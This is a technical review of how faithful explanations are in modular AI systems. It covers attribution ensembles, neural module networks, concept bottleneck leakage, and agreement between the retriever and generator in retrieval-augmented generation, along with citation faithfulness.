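Decker and colleagues tested combinations of seven attribution methods on 500 photographs and five image classifiers. They blurred random pixels and measured the squared gap between the change in output that an explanation implied and the actual change. A plain average of the seven methods had a larger gap than the best single method on all five classifiers. When the weights were chosen to minimise the gap, the combination's gap was 7 to 13 per cent smaller than that of the best single method.

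The researchers chose the weights using 50 random alterations of each picture and tested the result on 200 new ones. The improvement on one classifier also held when they replaced pixels with black or the picture's average colour instead of blurring them. This check matters because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on similar tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs.

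One combination in the experiment lowered the score of any pixel on which the methods disagreed. If agreement were a good sign of importance, this should have made the explanation more faithful. The combination's gap was within about one per cent of the plain average's on all five classifiers, and slightly larger on four. The improvement came from weights based on interventions, and favouring the pixels on which the methods agreed did not help.

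Decker and colleagues point out that combining explanations can't remove a mistake that all the methods share. Choosing the methods' weights for stability can also favour the wrong methods. Guided BackProp was the most stable single method on three of the four classifiers on which Decker and colleagues tested its stability, but its explanations hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

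More recent results are mixed. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combined LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which explains a prediction with a rule), weighting each method by its faithfulness, stability and simplicity. They ranked the three methods and the combination from 1 (most faithful) to 4 on at most ten cases from each of five datasets. The table shows the average ranks under one of their two main weighting schemes.

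| Dataset | Combination | Anchor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Student depression | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The combination came first on one dataset, tied for first on another and tied for last on a third. Its average over the five datasets is 2.3, compared with 2.2 for SHAP alone. With so few cases, hardly any of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant. Chatterjee and colleagues call the combination consistently strong, which describes its simplicity results better than its faithfulness results.

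Averaging can also hide real influence. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which averages explanations from several models, gives the example of an input with two equal positive scores and a negative score twice as large. The average is 0, although the input has a considerable effect in every explanation.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar problem with rankings in a system that predicts credit risk. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but tau between their rankings was only 0.43, and the input that LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The paper argues that averaging two such rankings produces a third that is "not the consensus of anything". It recommends combining the sets of important inputs without ranking them.

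*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a deeper reason to give up the exact order. It proves that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every input in order) at once. Suppose two passages always contain the same facts. One trained model may rely mostly on the first, and another, trained in the same way, mostly on the second. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but the two passages tie. The tie describes the models as a group, and any one of them may still rely mostly on one passage.

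*DeepFaith* (2025) instead collects explanations from several methods, removes duplicates, filters the rest, and trains a new explainer on them to score highly on measures of faithfulness. Removing duplicates is sensible whenever methods are combined, since near-copies such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP would otherwise count as two votes.

These combinations all merge several explanations of the same prediction. Explanations of two different modules can't be merged this way, because they describe different events. If a retriever's attribution gives a passage 0.9 and a generator's gives it 0.1, the passage may have been easy to find but of little use for the answer, and the average of 0.5 would describe neither module. An engineer can instead combine several methods for each module, choose the weights by intervening on that module, and only then compare the two results.

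## Can modules agree while one does another's job?

Modules can also agree because one of them has taken over another's work, as when the dog-finding module in a neural module network does part of the filtering module's job.

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design to answer questions about pictures. A program that analyses grammar turns each question into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards, a fourth keeps the places where the shifted marks overlap the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether any are left.

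The researchers trained all the modules together, with feedback only on the final answer, and wrote that each module's specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". But this training adjusts every module at once in whatever way reduces errors in the answer. As *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) notes, the modules are differentiable from end to end, so an error can be traced back through all of them, and nothing requires the correction to be made in the module named for the job.

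The 2015 network could also answer correctly when its modules had contributed little. It combined their prediction with one from a separate network that read only the question, partly because "brown" is a sensible guess for the colour of a bear even when the picture is poor.

### Five cars

Suppose a picture shows three red cars and two blue ones, and the question is how many cars are red. The program `count(filter[red](find[car]))` runs from the inside out. If each module does its own job, find marks all five cars, filter keeps the three red ones, and count returns 3. We can measure the agreement between two modules by their overlap, which is the number of regions both mark divided by the number at least one marks. For find and filter, the overlap is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

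Now suppose find has learned to mark only red cars. Filter has nothing left to remove, so it passes on the same three cars, and count again returns 3. The overlap is 1, so the modules agree perfectly, and the answer is still correct, but the program is unfaithful. Training on final answers does not discourage this, although the fault would show if someone asked how many cars there were.

Other modules can take over too. The table assumes that the network considers 36 regions of the picture, five of which contain the cars.

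| How the network works | Find marks | Filter marks | Answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each module does its own job | 5 cars | 3 red cars | 3 | 0.6 |
| Find also does filter's job | 3 red cars | 3 red cars | 3 | 1 |
| Count also does filter's job | 5 cars | 5 cars | 3 | 1 |
| Filter also does find's job | 36 regions | 3 red cars | 3 | 0.08 |

Agreement is higher than in the faithful network when an earlier or later module does the work of `filter`, and lower when `filter` does the work of `find`.

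### How much should faithful modules agree?

A module meant to change its input should produce something different from that input. The overlap between find and filter should equal the share of the cars that are red, which is 0.6 in this picture. It would be 1 if every car were red and 0 if every car were blue. A module that moves from a dog to the dog's tongue should mark a much smaller region than the one it was given. It is reasonable to expect high agreement only between modules with the same job, such as two detectors that both look for pedestrians.

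Attributions should differ for the same reason. A faithful attribution for find would highlight whatever makes something look like a car, while one for filter would highlight colour. If both highlighted colour, they would agree, but this would suggest that find was already selecting red cars.

To interpret an overlap score, a researcher therefore has to compare it with the score that faithful modules would produce, which depends on what the pictures contain. A picture in which every car is red doesn't help, because the overlap is 1 whether or not find has taken over filter's job. But if about 60 per cent of the cars are red, an average overlap of 0.95 would be a warning that find may be doing filter's job.

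### What the modules of real networks do

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether trained modules do what their names imply. One network judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. Another answered questions about text, which required steps such as counting, sorting or adding. The researchers gave the picture network the correct programs, so it could not fail by misreading the sentence. Experts drew the regions each module should output for 536 picture examples, and annotators marked the words each module should select for 215 questions about text.

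The picture network considered 36 candidate regions per picture. A candidate counted as matching an expert's region if the area they shared was more than half of the area they covered together. Precision is the share of the regions chosen by a module that match an expert's region, and recall is the share of the experts' regions that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

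In the car example, the find module that marks only red cars has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. The table gives the average F1 over all the picture examples. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the tool that proposed the candidate regions sometimes missed an object.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
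| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module's words read in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network was also the least faithful. Its faithfulness score of 0.11 is far below the 0.75 in the car example, so its modules had done more than merge two steps. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most regions, but the count module still returned the right number, three.

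The scores depend on how they are averaged. When the researchers pooled all the examples before calculating F1, the least and most faithful networks scored 0.11 and 0.38. When they averaged over every use of a module, the scores were 0.39 and 0.55. The same two networks ranked last and first under both methods.

For text, a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The faithfulness score adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the module gives each correct phrase, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A network trained on answers and some example programs scored 11.2. Training some of the modules on their own outputs as well lowered this to 6.5, and the score for correct answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100.

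These experiments compared each module with people's expectations, not with the other modules. They show that modules often don't do the jobs they are named for, but they don't show how often this increases agreement between modules.

### Three ways for a module to lose its job

Subramanian and colleagues traced the problem to three features of the design, one of which is a module powerful enough to bypass the others. The flexible count module received visual information about the regions as well as their probabilities, so it could learn to pick out the relevant objects itself, leaving find and filter with little useful feedback. The remedy is to give count only the probabilities. Adding them up can miscount, because twenty regions with a probability of 5 per cent each would count as one object, and two regions covering the same car would count as two. The researchers therefore also used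 a small module, with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, that learns to discount overlapping and improbable regions.

The text network had a similar bypass, a module that picked the answer straight from the passage. In networks trained without example programs, removing that module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Another cause is the way language models represent words. The vector for "car" in the phrase "red car" also carries information about "red", so a find module that receives only the vector for "car" can still learn to look for red cars. In one example, find marked none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was looking for llamas that were eating. The remedy is to blank out the other words before the model computes the vector. When this was done,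 find marked the llamas correctly.

The third cause is a missing module. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, a network should find all the touchdowns and then choose the longest. Without a module for choosing, the find module has to do both. When the researchers removed the sorting and comparison modules, the faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4.

Training modules directly on what they should output helps with all of these. The researchers first trained the picture network's find and filter modules on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using a different set of pictures whose objects people had already labelled. For text, they used simple rules to work out which numbers and dates some of the modules should select.

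The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with unfamiliar questions. If they did, engineers could test for that instead of faithfulness. The more faithful picture networks did no better on programs that were longer than those in training, used more filters, or combined modules in new ways, and the least faithful tended to do best. In the text experiment, training covered questions about maximums and "greater than", while the test covered minimums and "less than". Training the modules on their own outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

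### Honest mistakes

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of inherent interpretability still have to be verified. Subramanian and colleagues tested this claim for neural module networks, but they used answers supplied by people, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject in tests of faithfulness.

The objection matters because a module can do its own job badly. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a system that must determine whether a picture shows a laptop or a chair made of plastic. One module finds and crops the two objects, and another answers a question about each crop. The second module wrongly gives "no" a probability of 0.69 when asked whether the laptop is plastic, and the final answer is wrong too. The program still describes the steps faithfully, but a score based on human answers would count that module's output against the program.

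Some of the low scores for neural module networks probably have the same cause. In the most faithful picture network, the find module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 on safety pins. Find probably didn't take over another module's job whenever a safety pin appeared. The opposite error is also possible. A find module that marked everything on a road would get a perfect score for cars if the road held nothing else.

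Poor recognition can't explain all the results, however. Replacing the flexible count module raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28, although find still received the same pictures and words. Blanking out the other words raised F1 further, to 0.33, and withholding information from a module should not help it recognise objects. The gain from pretraining find and filter is harder to interpret, since training on labelled objects may have improved their recognition.

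A find module's mistakes can also help show whether it has taken over filter's job. If it has, it will miss only the cars that filter would have removed, whereas a module that sometimes overlooks cars will miss red ones as well as blue ones. The experts' markings could be used to tell these cases apart, but an average F1 combines them.

### Programs written by language models

Newer systems avoid one source of the problem by using ready-made modules. In *Visual Programming* (2022), a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models. Because nobody trains the modules together on the final answer, they can't learn to divide the work differently from what their names suggest. The program may still be wrong for the question.

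In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, that had produced correct answers. A third of the programs were still wrong, and 23 of the 100 needed substantial rewriting. In an invented example, a program for "Is the dog on the sofa black?" might find any dog and check its colour. If the picture contains only one dog, every step fits the next and the answer is right.

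This differs from the car example, because the computer carries out the steps in the program. The program is a faithful explanation of faulty reasoning, and agreement between the modules doesn't reveal the fault. Panagopoulou and colleagues looked for such faults using generated test pictures. A language model wrote descriptions of the pictures along with the expected answers, and an image generator drew the pictures. Choosing the program that passed the most tests reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40 per cent.

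Studies of errors give a more favourable picture of the programs. *Visual Programming* found that faulty programs affected 16 per cent of the examples on one set of questions, more than any other source of error. In 2025, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* examined 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few faulty programs; most errors came from the vision models. Language models may have become better at writing programs, but an analysis that starts from wrong answers also misses faulty programs that happen to give the right answer.

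### Modules that ignore what they receive

Many current models answer questions about a picture by cropping and enlarging parts of it as they reason. The crop looks like the reason for the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is by replacing every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the picture. The table shows accuracy on one benchmark of small visual details.

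| Model | No cropping | Its own crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

Thyme, which crops pictures by writing code, kept two of the three accuracy points it gained from cropping even when the crops were random. Across all five benchmarks, random crops changed its accuracy by about one point or less. In DeepEyes, a real crop raised the right answer's probability lead over the most likely wrong answer by 0.41 on average, and a random crop raised it by 0.36. Most of the added confidence therefore came from the act of cropping, not from what the crop showed.

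If a model crops the right object and then answers correctly, its cropping and answering steps appear to agree, but it may have read the answer from the full picture. Even this apparent agreement is sometimes missing. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites a finding by Hou and others that only about half of correct answers came with a crop that showed the object in question.

A faithful model's reasoning should sometimes disagree with its own crops. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) audits three models by comparing their responses to crops that contain the target and crops that miss it. Its standard is that the next reasoning step must fit what the crop shows, so that step should identify when the target is absent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often did this and requested another crop. Mini-o3 reached its crop limit in 84.8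 per cent of the runs with random crops, which accounts for part of its fall in accuracy. Its accuracy was still well below normal when the researchers made it answer anyway.

Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer, as in the early neural module networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a similar failure in a pair of language-model agents trained this way. A planning agent sets the steps for solving a maths problem, and a reasoning agent is supposed to carry them out. After training, the reasoning agent often only summarised or copied the planner's text, or wrote nothing.

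Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much the probabilities for the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell during training, and accuracy slipped from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. They traced part of the problem to a training formula that favoured shorter exchanges. Changing the formula, rewarding influential steps and letting the reasoning agent restart raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent. An agreement score would have favoured the agent that copied the planner, since copying almost guarantees matching text.

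### Hidden information between modules

Even when every module uses what it receives, an intermediate output's name may not describe its contents. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains how systems that combine neural networks with fixed rules can learn "reasoning shortcuts", in which wrongly identified concepts lead to correct answers. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its perception module reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car will still always stop when it should, so checking its decisions won't reveal the error. The planner's reason, "red light", will match the perception module's report even when the car has stopped for a pedestrian.

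Names can also be accurate but incomplete. A concept bottleneck model has one module that scores named concepts, such as "black wings", and another that uses the scores to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. The scores are supposed to explain the label. But because each score is a number rather than a yes or no, it can pass on information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. For example, the first module might give "red" a score of 0.95 for a red car facing left and 0.85 for a red car facing right. A person would read both as "red", but the second module could use the difference to tell which way the car was facing.

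*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about the spread in the concept scores. A doctor who corrected the score for the tumour's appearance could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to its appearance.

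Their list of causes resembles that of Subramanian and colleagues and includes representations that can carry too much information, an incomplete list of concepts, an unsuitable final module, and too little training on the concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to name the shape of an object in artificial pictures, using concepts that were poor guides to shape. On two datasets, the models identified every concept correctly and named the right shape almost 100 per cent of the time. Two designs that stop the final module from using the hidden detail in the scores also identified every concept correctly, but named the right shape only 24 and 30 per cent of the time. Most of the ordinary models' success therefore came from information that their explanations left out.

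Almudévar and colleagues then added a training penalty for any information in a score beyond its concept. Under the strictest penalty, accuracy on the artificial pictures fell to 25 and 30 per cent. On photographs of birds, where the concepts were more informative, it fell only from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent.

A model can also get a low leakage score because its concepts play no part in the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do, where 0 means no leakage. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the picture, not from its concepts.

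*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The paper compares two models that identify birds, one using only 22 concepts and the other using the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers. Training penalised the second model for wrong answers it gave when the researchers set all the concepts to their true values, which encouraged it to keep using the concepts. The second model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for the first, and recognised the concepts about as well.

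Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two separately trained copies of the restricted model (4.45). Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the leaky model therefore uses concepts in much the same way as the restricted one, and asks why people should call it less interpretable.

The overlap supports the claim that both models rely on the same concepts. It doesn't show that those concepts explain the leaky model's answers, because that model's advantage of 26 percentage points depends on the 500 unnamed numbers, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partially explain such a model and argues that a partial explanation is still useful. It can also be faithful, as long as nobody presents it as the whole reason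 for the answer.

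## What does agreement between a retriever and a generator show?

Researchers have measured agreement between modules most directly in retrieval-augmented generation, because its two modules handle the same passages. The retriever scores the passages to rank them, and an attribution can score the same passages by how much each contributed to the generator's answer. Randl and colleagues built RAG-E, a framework that explains both modules, and WARG (Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator), a measure that compares the results.

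### How RAG-E and WARG work

RAG-E explains the retriever with Integrated Gradients, which scores each word of the question and the passage. The retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question. The scores add up to the difference between the passage's similarity and the similarity computed for a baseline, a copy of the text with every word replaced by an "unknown word" symbol.

For the generator, RAG-E estimates each passage's Shapley value. The researchers hold the original answer fixed, because removing a passage could make the model write a different answer and the runs would then be hard to compare. They record the probability that the model gives each word of the original answer under different sets of passages. A passage's total contribution is the sum of its contributions to all the words.

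WARG first determines which passages the generator used. It divides each passage's contribution by the sum of all the positive contributions, and counts the passage as used if its share is more than 1.5 divided by the number of passages. With five passages, the share must exceed 0.3. A cut-off makes sense because the generators in the experiments treated passages almost as a yes-or-no matter, with a few far above the rest. The score is then:

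WARG = (mean retriever score of used passages − mean retriever score of unused passages) ÷ (the same difference if the generator had used the retriever's top h passages)

Here h is the number of passages the generator used. The score can't exceed 1, and the researchers set anything below −1 to −1. Suppose a retriever gives five passages the scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Passages the generator used | Mean score of used passages | Mean score of unused passages | Difference | Largest possible difference | WARG |
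|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| First and third | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Third only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Last two | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |

RAG-E explains both modules, but only the generator's explanation can affect WARG much. The retriever's word scores enter the formula as a total for each passage, and that total is the similarity score the retriever already had. Even if Integrated Gradients credited entirely the wrong words, the totals and WARG would be the same. In effect, WARG compares the retriever's ranking with an explanation of the generator.

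Another problem with using shares is that they don't measure how much the generator used the passages overall. Suppose a generator answers from its training, and the top passage raises the probability of the answer by only 0.004 while the others add nothing. The top passage's share is then 100 per cent, and WARG is 1, although the generator hardly used the passages.

A passage can have a large share without supplying the answer, as one of Randl and colleagues' examples shows. The question was who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever matched the words "ancient time" and returned passages about pharaohs, football and Emily Dickinson. The generator replied that none of them helped, and correctly named William Blake. In all four of the researchers' worked examples, including this one, the passages that stood out had shares of 33 to 45 per cent. The passages in this example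 can't have supplied Blake's name, but RAG-E counts contributions to every word of the reply, so they may have got their shares by influencing the words that dismissed them.

### How often do the two modules agree?

Randl and colleagues tested two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three small open generators. They used 200 single-fact questions from PopQA, 100 questions from QAMPARI that have several answers spread over different passages, and 100 conversational questions from TREC CAsT. The generator received ten passages for each question.

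They counted two kinds of mismatch. In wasted retrieval, the retriever's top passage falls outside the generator's top k. In noise distraction, the generator's top passage falls outside the retriever's top k. The table shows how often wasted retrieval occurred with DRAGON when k was 3.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 77.5% | 72.0% | 40.5% |
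| TREC CAsT | 40.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| QAMPARI | 23.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |

With Arctic Embed 2, every rate was within six percentage points of these, so the generator and the questions mattered much more than the retriever. Noise distraction ranged from 15 to 83 per cent.

If the generator ranked ten passages at random, the retriever's top passage would fall outside its top three 70 per cent of the time. On PopQA, Llama and Qwen therefore agreed with the retriever no more often than chance. This may be partly because a question about a single fact often needs only one passage. If the generator uses a different passage from the retriever's top one, the top one's rank among the nine barely used passages is close to random. WARG avoids this problem by ignoring the order of the unused passages.

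To check that WARG detects agreement at all, the researchers combined the retriever's top five passages with five random ones and assigned retriever scores that fell steadily from the first position in the prompt to the last. When the retrieved passages came first, the passages likely to be useful had the highest assigned scores, and average WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76, depending on the models and data. When the random passages came first, it was between −0.15 and −0.49. For ten retrieved passages in shuffled order, it was between 0 and 0.27. Ordinary rank correlation separated the cases less clearly, with averages of 0.30 to 0.65 when the retrieved passages came first.

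This tests the measure well because the researchers knew which passages were random. But they assigned the retriever's scores themselves, so the test doesn't involve an explanation of the retriever, and it can't show whether the generator's attributions were faithful.

The shuffled prompts also help with the problem of copying. The prompt told the generators that the passages ran from most to least relevant, so a generator might have favoured the first passage just because of its stated rank. All three generators did rely more on the early passages in the retriever's order, but when the researchers shuffled the passages, the attributions spread evenly over the positions. The generators were therefore mostly responding to the passages' content, at least in these short prompts, where passages averaged 50 to 90 words.

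### High agreement and correct answers

WARG had a statistically significant association with whether the answer was right on both PopQA and QAMPARI (p < 0.0001). Among answers that contained a correct label, those with a WARG above 0.5 outnumbered the others by more than two to one on PopQA and more than four to one on QAMPARI.

Randl and colleagues find this intuitive, since good alignment puts the relevant passages early in the prompt and gives the generator what it needs. Easy questions could produce the same pattern. If one passage plainly states the answer, the retriever will probably rank it first, and the generator will probably use it and answer correctly.

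None of this requires the explanations to be faithful. An attribution method that always credited the retriever's top passage would have a WARG of 1 on every question, whatever the generator did. A high WARG also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In another worked example, WARG was 1.000 and the answer was wrong. The researchers warn that untrained users may take a high WARG as direct evidence of truth and become overconfident in "aligned but incorrect answers".

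They tested faithfulness separately by masking parts of the input in order of their attribution scores, once starting with the most important and once with the least. If the attributions are faithful, the output should change early in the first case and late in the second. The size of this gap gives a faithfulness score, which is about 0 for random attributions and has a theoretical maximum of 1.

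For the retrievers, Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 on DRAGON and 0.73 on Arctic Embed 2. Plain gradients scored −0.18 on Arctic Embed 2, which is worse than random. For the generator, exact Shapley values scored 0.72 and the sampled version about 0.71. Two existing methods, ContextCite and MIRAGE, scored 0.38 and 0.25. Randl and colleagues say these scores are lower because the two methods explain the answer as a whole instead of word by word.

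These tests used 200 questions from another collection, MS MARCO, with five random passages each, and didn't use WARG. They support the attribution methods, but they don't show that answers with a high WARG have more faithful explanations than answers with a low one.

### Low agreement between faithful explanations

A retriever and a generator do different jobs, so faithful explanations of them may well differ. The terms "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction", however, imply that a mismatch is a fault.

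The retrievers in this study relied heavily on names and keywords. Nouns and proper nouns made up more than 70 per cent of the most important words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. For the question "Who was the screenwriter for May?", the retriever focused on the word "May" and returned ten passages from the film's page, most of them reviews and references. It ranked the opening passage first, which names Lucky McKee as the writer. The generator gave the right answer and credited that passage, yet WARG was only 0.48. WARG would have been 1 if only the top passage had counted as used, so the attributions must have counted at least one lower-ranked passage.

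Whether a passage helps a generator also depends on what the generator already knows. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a passage's usefulness to a model as the model's accuracy with that passage minus its accuracy without any. They identified the useful passages for each of four language models and found that each model did best with its own set. Passages that people had marked as relevant were often second best. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a passage containing that fact has a usefulness of 0, although a retriever would be right to rank it first.

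*Less is More for RAG* (2026) also compares relevance with usefulness. It kept the generator and the five candidate passages fixed for 2,724 questions and varied only the selection and order of the passages. It concludes that relevance does not reliably indicate how much a passage helps the generator, and that the mismatch grows when the generator receives several passages instead of one.

Repetition can also lower agreement. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) points out that when many documents contain the same information, each has a low Shapley value because the others can replace it. Suppose a question needs two facts, and each adds 0.45 to the probability of the answer. The retriever's top three passages all contain the first fact, and only the fifth contains the second. The Shapley values are 0.15 for each of the top three, 0 for the fourth and 0.45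 for the fifth.

The fifth passage has half of the total Shapley value and each of the top three has a sixth, so only the fifth passes the threshold of 0.3. With the same retriever scores as before, WARG is −1, the worst possible. Yet the Shapley values are exact, and the retriever's top three passages were useful, together contributing the other half of the total. An engineer who tried to raise WARG here might remove the fifth passage and lose the answer.

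### Citations that support an answer but did not produce it

Many systems ask the generator to cite its own sources, which takes much less compute than calculating Shapley values. Such a citation can be correct without being faithful, as in the example of Germany's capital. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, make the same point about programs that check whether a passage implies an answer. These programs can find a plausible source even if the model didn't use it and answered from memory.

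The test with planted words, which Khan and Bhuyan used in the Heath Ledger example, comes from Wallat and colleagues. They ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources, and planted short statements from the model's own answers in passages. When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it for the statement in 12 per cent of cases. The figure was 57 per cent for passages that the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55 per cent for passages that it had already cited for something else. These figures cover only the new answers that repeated the old statement, about two thirds of the total.

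A high count can mislead unless researchers know how often the model would cite the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added this control when they repeated the experiment on a smaller model. When they altered passages that the model already cited for another statement and counted any citation, the model cited the altered passage in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Without the planted words, it cited the passage in every case, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, the planted words accounted for 11 to 20 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

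They then tested whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. Three search agents started from the same weights as the smaller model but were trained further with rewards for correct answers. Two of them moved their citations to the planted words about as often as the original model did. The third did so slightly more often on every question set, but the difference was statistically significant on only one (5.9 per cent against 2.9). The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. All the models received the same five passages, so the result might differ when agents run their own searches.

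The process that makes a model cite a document can be partly separate from the process that produces its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones controlled whether a citation appeared. An important signal was whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

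Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and had almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. If citations can change this much while the answers stay the same, they are weak evidence of where the answers came from. The study tested one small model, and its analysis of the model's internal values used short questions with a single document.

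This finding matters for agreement between modules because the retrievers in Randl and colleagues' study also relied on names. If a passage contains the name in the question, the retriever may rank it first and the generator may cite it for that reason, even when the answer came from the model's training. A score that compared citations with the retriever's ranking would then be high because both modules matched names. WARG is less prone to this problem because it uses attributions calculated by removing passages.

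A more direct check is to change the facts in the passages. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces the answer's key value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the model again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it relied on memory. The paper discards cases where the model gives both values or neither, and questions that already contain the value. Because the value is replaced in all the passages at once, the test can't show which passage the model used.

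### Audits of retrieval systems

Some audits in 2026 measured the parts of a retrieval system separately. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compares three things: whether the answer is right, whether the cited documents are the ones that people marked as containing the necessary facts, and whether removing a document changes the output. On 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document, 53.5 per cent of the answers were right, and the average citation score was 71.6 per cent. The model often cited the right documents but still gave the wrong answer.

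Neither figure measures influence. Measuring it would have required running the model about eleven times per question, so Faizan and Alharthi report the removal test only for individual examples. One question asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and its citations passed the check. But removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably. The citations were correct but left out much of what influenced the output. However, the method makes such cases easy to find, because its threshold for "influential" is at least the median influence for each question. About half of the documents will therefore usually qualify, even if all the effects are small.

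González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measure a different kind of consistency, between the texts a system uses and its answer. They wrote a small collection of clean documents and made altered versions of it, one of which added copies containing false facts. They put the same 25 questions to each version and recorded the average similarity between the question and the retrieved passages, and a language model's average rating of how well the answer fitted those passages without contradiction.

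| Collection | Retrieval similarity | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 0.871 | 0.984 |
| Clean documents and copies with false facts | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Badly structured documents | 0.846 | 0.932 |
| All of these, and documents with both faults | 0.865 | 0.924 |

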